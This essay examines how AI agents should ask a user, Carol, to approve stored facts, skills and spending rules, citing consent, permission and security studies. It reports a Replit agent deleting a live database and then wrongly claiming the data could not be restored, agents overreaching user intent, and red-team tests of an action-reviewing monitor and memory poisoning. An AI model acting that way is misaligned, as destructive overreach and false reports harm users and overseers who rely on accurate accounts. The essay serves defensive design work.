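When Carol gets a request for a self-change, it would help her to know whether the line is an instruction the model reads or a limit the software checks. If the payment software enforces the $40 limit, she can work out that approving the request would allow any number of purchases, each under $40. That makes Friday's request the easiest of the three to understand, though it is probably also the riskiest. Software couldn't enforce "Tell Carol about anything unusual before you act" in the same way, because it can check an amount of money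 but has no fixed test for what is unusual. That instruction only worked as well as the model's judgement, and Carol can't tell from the October diff how much protection she would lose by replacing it.

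## How should a request to keep something be worded?

Carol would find Friday's request easier to judge if it showed whether her payment software enforces the $40 limit. A designer could add that line in a few minutes. Designers of phone permissions, security warnings and cookie banners have tried many changes like this, and researchers have tested quite a few of them. Some helped people tell good requests from bad ones, while others only got more people to agree.

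### Describing what will happen

"Pay $20 from your card whenever Elsie's lunch balance falls below $5?" describes what will happen to Carol's money, so she can compare it with what she wants. If the request were worded "Save skill: top-up-school-lunch?", it would instead describe what the software will do to a file.

Specific wording seems to help in security warnings. A researcher who tested malware warnings with David Modic reports on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper that people ignored a general warning that a web page might harm their computer. They paid attention to a warning that the page would try to install malware to steal their bank and card details.

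Replacing a technical word with a plainer one does much less. For *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) showed 32,225 visitors to a German shopping website a notice that mentioned either "cookies" or "your data". People were slightly more likely to make a choice when the notice mentioned cookies, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect. "Your data" may be plainer than "cookies", but a visitor still can't tell from it what the site will do.

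Phone app developers often write a sentence explaining why their app is asking for a permission. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) examined 720 of these sentences and found that 58% named a particular feature, 12% were vague and 30% gave no purpose. They then tested different wordings on 960 people. One version asked for the camera so that the app would "work correctly". Another explained that the app couldn't scan documents without the camera, and promised that no personal data would leave the phone. With the more detailed version, people approved the request more often and felt better informed, more satisfied and more in control.

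Naming the feature is useful, but a dishonest developer could make the same promise about personal data. The developer would presumably get more approvals, and people would feel just as well informed.

### Asking when it matters

In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) argue that the way a phone asks should depend on the permission. If the user can easily undo an action, or the worst result of abuse is annoyance, the phone should allow it without asking and record which app did it. If the user starts the action or can alter it, the approval should be part of the task. For example, when an app writes a text message, the phone shows an editable preview and sends it only after the user taps "send". The phone should show a separate yes-or-no box only when neither approach works, and ask at installation only when an app must later act without the user.

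Felt and colleagues applied this guide to 83 permissions. The phone could grant 55% automatically and build another 23% into the task, which left 16% for a yes-or-no box and 6% for a request at installation. The guide draws on earlier research into attention, but they didn't test whether people made better decisions on a phone designed this way.

An editable preview would suit the penicillin note. Carol could add "rash, no trouble breathing" before saving it, which a yes-or-no question doesn't let her do.

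The agent asks to save the note long before the note matters, though, much as old Android phones asked for permissions at installation. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) compared early answers with later ones. For an average of 32 days, 131 people carried phones that occasionally asked them whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Approval at installation matched their answers only 25% of the time. Reusing the answer a person gave when an app first used a permission matched 84% of the time. Software that also considered the circumstances and the person's past decisions reached at least 95%.

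An earlier experiment, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), helps explain why a first answer goes out of date. In it, 36 people used modified phones for a week and then looked at screenshots from when apps had requested protected data. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps visible at the time and 43% of requests from apps running out of sight. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. But apps made sensitive requests about every 20 seconds on average, far too often for the phone to ask each time.

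An agent would share Elsie's allergy much less often than that. It could ask Carol on Monday whether the sentence is right, and ask again before it first gives the note to a new kind of recipient. She would then decide about the summer camp with the camp's form in front of her. Nobody has tested this with stored facts, but it would mean that on Monday she wouldn't have to imagine every future use.

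Good timing can also raise approvals without improving decisions. In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people tried mock-up apps that requested permissions either at launch or when a feature needed them, with or without an explanation. People approved more requests when the app waited until the feature needed the permission, whether or not it explained why. Explanations also raised approvals, especially at launch. The researchers measured what people approved and how they felt about it, but not how well they could spot a bad request.

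### Drawing the eye to one detail

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in. The installation box named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the o's, for others. The 2,277 people who reached the box saw either an ordinary version or one of several designs that drew attention to the publisher's name.

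In a separate experiment, people repeatedly clicked "yes" in the same box for up to two and a half minutes. Then a line of text that had never mattered changed to an instruction to click "no". The last column of the table shows how many people followed that instruction the first time it appeared. I used the published counts to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell bad requests from good ones.

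| Design | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real one | d′ | Noticed the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 39% | 37% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Important text in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Highlight moves to the text, with a short delay | 69% | 40% | 0.7 | 59% |
| User must retype the text | 68% | 40% | 0.7 | 74% |

With the ordinary box, people could hardly tell the two publishers apart. The other designs helped without making people much more suspicious of the real Microsoft. Yellow text worked well when it was new but was almost useless after repetition. The designs that made people wait or type remained much more effective. However, the repeated box had nothing to do with security, and some people may have looked for the "no" button because the delays annoyed them.

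Users need to know why a detail matters as well as notice it. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick out that name afterwards. In a smaller experiment with the ordinary box, 57% let a game store a website cookie and 51% gave it access to every file on the computer. A moving highlight and a five-second delay cut those figures to 36% and 27%, so people mostly became more reluctant to approve anything. People can spot a misspelled "Microsoft" just by reading it, but they have to know what a game needs before "all files and folders" looks wrong.

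Carol knows how much she adds to the lunch account, so highlighting "$50" would probably help her, but highlighting "runs retry.py" would not. Designers would also have to use delays sparingly. Even after practice, having to swipe across the important text added three or four seconds to each request, which is fine three times a week but not forty times a day.

### Making people think before they accept

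A more demanding design has the user think before seeing the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

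When the AI was wrong and people saw its suggestion immediately, 64% of their choices repeated its mistake. When they had to stop and think first, 48% did, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. Over all the questions, thinking first did not improve results, because the AI was usually right.

People were only slightly less satisfied with the designs that made them think. They rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their trust in the AI and their wish to use it often were also slightly lower, but those differences weren't statistically significant. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction might therefore choose the one that leads users to approve the most mistakes.

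For Friday's request, the software could ask "How much may your agent spend without asking you?" and leave the box empty. If Carol types $15, the agent's proposed $40 will look high. The same method could help the user catch a wrong amount in the lunch skill, but it would be pointless for the penicillin note, where the user has nothing to work out.

### Short standard labels

App stores already have something like a standard label for privacy. Apple's privacy nutrition label and Google Play's data safety section both condense long privacy policies into a few categories. Elbitar and colleagues cite a series of studies in which developers and users had trouble interpreting these labels correctly. If a developer misunderstands the form, the label will be wrong no matter how carefully a user reads it.

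The tool lists in skill files are often wrong too. In both cases, the product's maker fills in the label. A label for an agent's requests would be more trustworthy if software filled in as much of it as possible.

With a standard label, Carol would learn where to find the amount, but she would also learn that the "source" line is nearly always boring. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' repetition experiment, most people who saw the ordinary box missed the change in a line like that. A compromise would be to keep the fields in a fixed order and add a highlight and a short delay only when one of them contains something unusual. The software would have to recognize what is unusual, which it can do for an amount or an unfamiliar sender but not reliably for a sentence.

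### How a screen can manufacture consent

The design of a cookie banner can greatly affect how people answer it. In another experiment, Utz and colleagues compared notices with pre-ticked boxes to notices with empty ones. Around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted every kind of cookie when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the boxes were empty. Most of the others ignored the notice.

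The difference is even larger among people who submitted an answer. Utz and colleagues compared their results with about three million answers in records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to websites.

| | Accepted everything, boxes empty | Accepted everything, boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% | 98.84% |

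Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs, so differences between websites may explain some of the gap in the second row. That explanation is unlikely for the German website, which assigned its designs to visitors in rotation. Visitors can't have wanted nearly all the cookies with one notice and hardly any with the other, so their answers mostly reflect which boxes the designer had ticked.

Hiding the refusal button also makes people more likely to consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, recruited 40 people in the US and added consent notices to websites they visited. When "reject all" wasn't on the first page, the chance of consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still reach the button on another page, but 93.1% of interactions never went beyond the first. Most participants were young and had a degree, and many came from a computer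 science mailing list, so other people might be even less likely to look for the button.

Such designs were common. Of 680 British websites that Nouwens and colleagues checked, only 12.6% made refusing everything as easy as accepting it, and 56.2% used boxes that were already ticked. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), Google was fined €150 million partly because it hid the option to refuse.

An agent's request could use the same methods. Monday's request could have a large "Keep" button and a small "More options" link, with the boxes for clinics, camps and insurers already ticked. Carol's approval would then be very weak evidence of who she wants to know about Elsie. At a minimum, the refusal button should be on the same page as the approval button and just as easy to see, and the boxes for optional uses should start unticked.

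Nouwens and colleagues also found that showing detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. So a more informative request from an agent may get fewer approvals, which would give a company a reason to keep requests vague. But fewer approvals wouldn't prove that users had understood the details, because a longer request may just look more alarming.

### When the agent writes its own request

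A phone app shows the same explanation to everyone who installs it, so a journalist or a suspicious customer can check it. An agent may write a new explanation for each user and each request. If it tells Carol that the lunch skill "saves you time on school payments", probably nobody else will ever see that explanation.

An agent could write a misleading description without intending to deceive anyone. It might leave out an awkward step because it seemed minor. A malicious email that had influenced the skill might also influence the description. If a company trained its agent to get more approvals, the agent could learn wording that persuades people rather than informs them.

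*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding service Replit deleted a live database. The agent then reported that nobody could reverse the deletion, but restoring the data worked. The slides conclude that an agent's own report isn't evidence of what it did. An agent's description of what it would like to do deserves the same caution.

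*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI's task in those tests was to persuade people, but an agent that asks to save a lunch skill normally has no such goal and only a sentence or two to make the request. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary approval requests manipulate people. It is more relevant if Carol asks "Why do you need this?" and the agent starts arguing for its request.

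Separate software can fill in some of the request without relying on what the agent says. It can copy the exact sentence, count the lines of code, identify the card and compare the old spending limit with the new one. It can also list the emails and web pages the agent had open, though it may not be able to identify which ones led to the request. It can't explain in plain English why the skill would be useful, or predict that the agent will bring up Elsie's allergy when it compares insurance.

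Exact fields have limits too, because an accurate list of what the lunch skill can do could describe a thief's skill just as well. I would therefore show the software's fields first and the agent's sentence underneath, labeled as the agent's own description. A different AI model could check whether the two agree and hold back a request that mentions $20 when the file contains $50. This seems feasible, at least for obvious mismatches, because a model judged edits to skill files well in Leshin and colleagues' tests.

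### What would the purchase screen look like for a kept item?

ChatGPT Wallet ties each approval to particular items, a total and a card, which is close to what Carol needs when she is buying one thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

The UT Austin slides describe how software can tie an approval to exactly what the person saw. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the proposal, a code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The approval is valid only for that fingerprint, can be used once, and expires after a short time, 15 minutes in the example. Just before acting, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed, and afterwards it records what happened. If a teacher approves publishing 120 grades and one grade then changes,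 the teacher has to approve them again.

Some of this carries over easily to a stored fact or a skill. The user approves the exact text instead of the items in the basket, and the approval should lapse if the text changes. In place of the card, the user approves which accounts the agent may use and which people it may tell. But a 15-minute limit makes no sense for something Carol wants to keep for a year.

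The total is the hardest part of a purchase request to replace, because it caps the cost, and a saved lunch skill has no cap unless somebody adds one. If the skill were limited to one $20 payment a week for a 36-week school year, it could spend at most $720. A stored fact has no price, but a list of permitted recipients and an end date would limit its use.

OpenAI seems to be moving towards something like this for purchases. In a statement Steele quotes, the company says it expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods, with clear records of what they authorized. Similar records would be even more useful for stored facts. If Carol could see that the agent had used the penicillin note on a camp form in June, she would no longer have to rely on what she predicted when she saved it.

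### The three requests, rewritten

Here are three bad versions, none of which contains a false statement.

On Monday, the agent asks, "Can I remember Elsie's health details to help keep her safe?" It found one allergy but is asking to keep all of her health details. The large button is labeled "Keep her safe", so refusing feels like neglecting a child, and the only way to refuse is on a settings page.

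Tuesday's version is "Save skill top-up-school-lunch for faster payments?" It omits the amount, the card and the circumstances in which the agent will pay.

On Friday, the agent writes, "You've approved my last six purchases. Shall I stop bothering you about small ones?" Carol never sees the $40 figure, and the agent uses her earlier approvals as a reason to ask her less often. The other button is "Not now", so she can postpone the question but can't refuse for good.

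The better versions use the same six fields each time:

| Field | Monday: allergy | Tuesday: lunch account | Friday: small purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is kept | "Elsie is allergic to penicillin." | Steps for adding $20 to Elsie's lunch account, with 60 lines of code | A rule that lets your agent spend less than $40 without asking |
| Source | Email from the pediatrician's office, received Monday | Your agent wrote this after Tuesday's payment. Nobody has checked the code | Your agent suggested this after you approved six purchases |
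| When it will be used | Booking medical care or buying medicine for Elsie | When her balance falls below $5, at most once a week | Any purchase under $40, in any shop |
| What it newly permits | Telling a clinic or pharmacy without asking you. The agent must ask before telling anyone else | Paying from the card ending in 4417 without asking you, up to $720 in total. Following notices on the payment site | Any number of purchases. Two a day at $39 would cost $2,340 in 30 days |
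| When it expires | Reminder to check it in one year | Last day of the school year | In 30 days |
| How to undo it | Delete it under "Memory". The email will stay in your inbox | Remove it under "Skills". This won't refund past payments | Turn it off under "Payments". This won't refund past purchases |

All three would end with buttons of equal size labeled "Keep", "Change" and "Don't keep".

Filling in the fields exposes problems that better wording can't fix. A designer who has to write "any number of purchases" will probably see that the rule needs a monthly limit. The lunch skill follows whatever notices appear on a payment site, and the designer should remove that step, not just disclose it. The payment software also has to enforce the limits the request states. Otherwise, the $720 line will make Carol feel safer than she is.

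Monday's request is now about 75 words long and takes nearly 20 seconds to read instead of three. That length seems reasonable for a child's allergy but excessive for an airline seat. Moving half the fields to a second page would save time, but the cookie experiments suggest that few people would open that page.

The evidence for the six fields is uneven:

| Field | Nearest evidence | Evidence or conjecture? |
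|---|---|---|
| What is kept | Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when the requests were in plain words | Evidence, but for single actions |
| Source | People refused a fake publisher more often when the design drew attention to its name, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found | Evidence, but for installing software |
| When it will be used | People's answers depended on what an app was doing, as Wijesekera and colleagues found | Evidence that use matters; conjecture that a forecast helps |
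| What it newly permits | Yan's participants recognized plain overreach, but people barely distinguished a cookie from access to all files | Mixed evidence |
| When it expires | Answers that people gave early often failed to match what they wanted later | Conjecture that an end date helps |
| How to undo it | No test of its effect on decisions | Conjecture |

The undo field might even do harm, because someone who believes a mistake is easy to reverse may look at the request less carefully. Deleting a note also doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent using it.

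### An experiment that would test the wording

Researchers could test these requests by planting bad ones, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did with the fake publisher. Each bad request would differ from a harmless version in a single detail, such as $50 instead of $20 or an unknown sender instead of the pediatrician. If people refused the bad version more often than the harmless one, that detail would be the reason.

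The experiment would need about 600 adults with no software background. Each would look after an invented family's agent on their own phone for 15 weekdays. They would get a page listing the family's usual lunch payment, the children's allergies and the people the parents trust with medical information. They would not get a list of requests to refuse, because such a list made the task easier for the students in the app experiment.

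Each person would see four requests a day, or 60 in total. Six would be bad, with two each for stored facts, skills and self-changes, spread over the three weeks. The software would randomly assign 150 people to each of four designs:

- a one-sentence summary by the agent
- the six fields, all written by the agent
- the six fields, filled in by separate software wherever possible
- the software's fields, with a highlight and short delay on anything unusual

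A real agent should write the summaries, including those for the bad requests. If the researchers wrote misleading summaries themselves, they could make the software's fields look as good as they liked.

The experiment would mainly measure the share of bad requests people refused (H), the share of good ones they refused (F), and d′. Suppose people refused 40% of the bad requests when shown the agent's summary and 50% when shown the software's fields. With 150 people in each group and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the experiment would have about an 85% chance of detecting that difference, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

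The researchers should also record how long people took to decide and how many switched the requests off. After some decisions, they could ask a question such as "Might the summer camp see this?" to check whether people understood what they had approved. Participants wouldn't know that some requests were planted, so the researchers would have to tell them at the end. Fewer than 2% of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' participants objected to a similar deception.

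A real household would probably see far fewer than six bad requests in 60, so another group should get just one, in the last week. Testing with an invented family also can't show whether people would protect their own secrets. To test that, volunteers could use the best design with their own agents for a month, then review a record of how the agent had used each item and mark the approvals they regretted.

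If H and F rose together while d′ stayed the same, the new wording would only have made people warier. If the software's fields raised d′ but the agent's own fields didn't, the benefit would come from who fills in the form rather than from the form itself, and companies should stop letting agents describe their own proposals unchecked. If the agent's single sentence worked as well as all six fields, the longer request would waste people's time.

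## Which decisions should not rest on the user's approval?

Clearer wording can help Carol notice that a lunch payment is $50 instead of $20, but it can't help her judge retry.py, the 60 lines of code attached to the skill, because she doesn't read code. Asking her anyway gives her very little protection and makes any bad result look like her fault. Designers can instead have software review the action, apply a standing rule, limit the damage the action can do, or have somebody else decide.

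### Software that reviews each action

Anthropic's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, is a well-documented example of an automated check. Its reviewing model quickly screens risky actions, then examines any it flagged more carefully. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

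Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had already flagged these sessions for review, and they all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

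This comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode more than halves the harm, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its software flagged in each mode. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sessions were seriously harmful in both modes, and the software flagged all of them. If it flagged 159 manual sessions per 1,000 but 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. People who approve actions by hand may also do riskier work, since Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

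Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. The check also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate in everyday use.

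In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving very few for the check to block.

The check's mistakes with ordinary overreach are probably more relevant to Carol. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A household version might mistake "sort out Elsie's lunch money" for permission to change the card on the account.

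On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check will therefore replace approval requests for many people who never write code. All the figures Anthropic published with the original decision concern Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check handles a family's calendar or shopping.

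### Are stored facts harder to review than commands?

A reviewing model can compare a command with what the user asked for, but when an agent wants to remember something, the user often hasn't asked for anything, and any harm comes later.

The source of a fact matters a great deal, but auto mode's reviewing model isn't designed to check it. The model doesn't receive the emails or web pages the agent has read, although a separate scan checks them for malicious instructions. Withholding them makes the reviewing model harder to attack, but Anthropic accepts that it can't distinguish details the agent looked up from details it made up. If the agent wanted to save "The school has a new account for lunch payments", a check with the same design couldn't verify whether the school had written that.

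Auto mode also lets an agent edit files inside a project folder without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. An agent that kept its notes and skills in such a folder could change them without review too, and few households would inspect the edits later.

Goel and colleagues found that controls on what memory software saves and controls on what it later recalls each made its memory more resistant to planted entries. But they didn't test whether the software asks for approval when the user's own rules require it.

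A check can also be too strict to be useful. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports one test run with an older model in which the software rejected all 23 possible memories, which kept out malicious entries but left the memory empty. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that raised an alarm whenever an agent recalled something and then sent a message. An agent stealing a secret does that, but so does one that remembers a deadline and emails the team about it, and the steps differ only in the recipient.

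Even a detector that checked the recipient couldn't determine whether Carol wants the summer camp to have Elsie's medical details. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that a more capable model can't solve this kind of problem, because the request lacks the necessary information. Software can learn to predict many of a user's answers, but it has to prompt the user when a predicted preference is uncertain.

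### Rules that keep whole subjects out of memory

Carol could instead tell the agent once that some subjects are off limits. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget, then sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. These include subjects familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and less obvious ones, such as negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable moments and tensions with friends or colleagues. Context matters too, since someone may be happy for an AI to remember their profession but not that they are secretly looking for another job.

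The researchers turned these categories into a prototype called Fence. All 15 are ticked at the start, and the user unticks any that the AI may remember. A model then labels each message. If a conversation touches on a protected category, the AI can still use the information during that conversation, but Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and by default deletes it after 24 hours. The user can make an exception.

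Fifteen people each did the same task twice, once with Fence and once with an ordinary system in which they had to delete unwanted memories afterwards. The order varied between participants, and the task used an invented situation based on something the participant had once wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary system, only three found the page for managing memories. Seven told the AI to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

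Twelve of the 15 participants found Fence's memory easier to understand, ten found Fence more usable, and ten trusted it more. It didn't significantly reduce mental effort. The participants already worried about AI memory, and the experiment measured their opinions, not how much private information stayed out of memory. Fence also explained its decisions on screen, so some of the benefit may have come from the explanations rather than the rules.

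Fence still has an advantage over the rules in Yan's experiment, where most people chose "ask" and then approved much of the overreach. In Fence, a protected category means "no" unless the user makes an exception, so a tired user who does nothing stays protected.

Its classifier isn't reliable enough to guarantee that. In a test with 1,300 messages, the model that Fence uses caught 82% of the cases where a category applied, and 68% of the labels it gave were right. Suppose Carol mentioned the same health problem once in each of ten conversations. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one mention reached memory would be about 87% (1 − 0.82^10, before rounding). With the best model in the test, it would be 44%. Errors on the same subject are probably correlated, which would lower both figures.

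The penicillin note shows the opposite problem. Fence would exclude it by default because it is about both health and family. Xu and colleagues recognize that someone may want health information excluded but an allergy remembered. They still favor strict defaults, because a user can add a missing fact later but may not be able to undo saving an unwanted one. That reasoning is weaker for an allergy, because Carol might not discover it was missing until after the agent had filled in a medical form.

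*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a commercial version from Anthropic in August 2026. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health and religious beliefs. If users allow it to, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one of these subjects. It never stores certain facts, including criminal history and immigration status. But Fence's separate categories would suit Carol better, because Claude has a single switch for all the optional subjects, so she couldn't let it remember the allergy without also letting it remember her politics.

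### Limits that make mistakes cheap

Approval protects Carol only if she can spot the problem, but a limit works even if she can't, because it reduces the harm or how many times it happens.

Friday's rule has no monthly total. If the payment software enforced a cap of $100 a month, the rule could not cost Carol more than that in any month, whether or not she had understood it. A cap that is too low would bring back the requests it was supposed to replace.

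An expiry date limits how many times a mistake can repeat. If the lunch skill added an avoidable $3 fee every week, it would waste $108 over a 36-week school year, but only $12 if it expired after four payments. Under the earlier assumptions about the fee, reading the skill would then be worth about 15 seconds of Carol's time instead of a little over two minutes. But renewing it every four weeks would mean nine nearly identical approvals a year, and she might stop reading them, so it makes more sense for the skill to expire at the end of the school year.

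A trial run can reveal effects that someone reading the command would miss. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs a command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace. Caper records which files the command changed and what it tried to send, then gives another AI model a short report. If that model approves, the changes take effect; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier copy.

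The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, a d′ of about 3.3. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it could not tell what the tool would do.

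In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's check with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells. They suggest that a report of what a command did is much more useful than the command's text when the harm is hidden in a program.

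A similar trial could show whether retry.py changes files unrelated to its task. But the sealed copy has no internet access, and a payment script can't do much without it. The script might also behave differently on another day.

Undoing a mistake afterwards works less well. Another system in the same tests let the agent review and reverse its own changes after each command, but 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. Neither system could get back a password that had already left the computer. Carol could easily delete the stored fact about Elsie's health, but she can't take back an email telling a stranger about it, so the agent should ask before sending one.

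The simplest limit makes the harmful action impossible, for example by letting an agent read email but not delete it. Willison accepts Anthropic's case against constant approval requests but wants more independent evidence that auto mode stops attacks. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Such limits can also reduce approval requests. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that confining Claude Code to a restricted environment cut its approval prompts by 84%.

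Software can't enforce every rule, however. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined prohibitions that people had written in instruction files for Claude Code. Built-in controls could enforce only 16.6% of them by an automated count, and human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. The controls apply to commands, file locations and websites, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. "Never share Elsie's medical details" has the same problem. Software can stop the agent from emailing anyone outside an approved list, but it can't reliably recognize every sentence that reveals her allergy.

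### Letting somebody else decide

In smart homes, one person often installs the door lock, the cameras and the thermostat, and usually ends up controlling them for everyone. Carol's brother-in-law could do the same for her agent. He could block skills that haven't passed a scan and set a spending cap, which would spare her decisions she can't make well.

But the person in charge may know more about the technology than about the family. He can set the cap, but he doesn't know whether Carol wants the babysitter to see the penicillin note. Other people, including the children and anyone who joins the household later, may have no say. Control over an agent's memory can also let one adult read what another has told it, which could be dangerous in an abusive relationship.

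Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who shared AI accounts deleted sensitive questions, used temporary chats or avoided private subjects because others might read the history. Someone may not ask about a health problem at all if a relative would find out.

Anthropic's business plans divide control more sensibly. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account decides whether memory is available, but each member can turn it off. A family could similarly let one person set limits on money and code while everyone old enough controls what the agent remembers about them. Carol would still decide for Elsie, but Owen could have a say in whether the agent keeps the note about his reading.

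### What agent companies have built

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 research papers and 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and counted how many used each way of controlling an agent.

| Control | Agent systems (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approval requests | 15 | 5 |
| Written rules | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted information | 0 | 8 |
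| Checks of actions against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

They take this as strong evidence that people need to stay involved, because companies working separately chose similar controls. But an approval request is easy to build and shifts some responsibility to the user, so its popularity doesn't show that it works. The zero for intent checks also seems out of date, because auto mode compares actions with what the user asked for, and it became a default in August.

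The review also found weaknesses in the popular controls. Permissions tend to grow as people click "always allow", and only two of the systems had a way to narrow them again. Rules written by ordinary users usually work only if the agent's model follows them, while rules enforced by software tend to need a developer or administrator. A household user therefore gets the less reliable kind unless the designer provides simple settings, such as a box for a monthly spending limit.

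### Does removing the request remove the user's say?

Carol can at least say no when her agent asks. If it stops asking, the company that sells it decides more of what happens in her home. The company chooses which subjects are sensitive, which purchases look normal and when its own software has made a mistake. It may also earn more when agents run longer without interruption.

A company that sets the rules for an agent's memory can change them, and the new settings may not offer the choice users want. Claude, for example, used to summarize a conversation after it ended, but now saves facts during it. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause in which someone might have decided that a conversation wasn't worth keeping. Claude also now shares one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks.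 According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users can pause or erase this memory but can't turn it off only in Cowork.

Defenders of automation can reply that Carol decides little by tapping yes to something she doesn't understand. If she can't tell a safe version of retry.py from a dangerous one, the company has in effect already decided for her by writing the software that shows it to her, and her tap mainly gives the company a record of consent.

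That reply is convincing about the code but not about the allergy. Carol knows which people she trusts with Elsie's medical details, and a company that answered for her would be guessing. She may also object to a safe purchase because of a preference she hasn't stated, which no security check can detect.

When the software stops asking for approval, the user keeps some control only if she can inspect what it allowed and tighten its limits. Otherwise, someone like Carol loses a real choice, even if she used to make it badly. Xu and colleagues recommend that the system record what happened, rather than relying on the model's own account. Outside researchers should also test the automated check, because the company that sells the agent benefits from a good result.

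### Who should decide the three requests?

Each request contains several decisions, and they shouldn't all go to the same person or program.

| Decision | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|
| **Monday:** Is the allergy note correct, and should the agent keep it? | Carol |
| Did it come from the pediatrician's email? | Software, which shows her the source |
| May a new kind of recipient, such as the camp, see it? | Carol, when the agent first wants to share it |
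| **Tuesday:** Should the agent add $20 to Elsie's account when the balance is low? | Carol |
| Does retry.py do anything dangerous? | A scanner and a trial run |
| Can a payment exceed $20, or happen twice in a week? | Payment software, which blocks it |
| May the agent follow any notice on the payment site? | Nobody; the designer should remove the step |
| **Friday:** How much may the agent spend in a month without asking? | Carol, from the payment settings |
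| Has the agent reached that amount? | Payment software, which stops further purchases |

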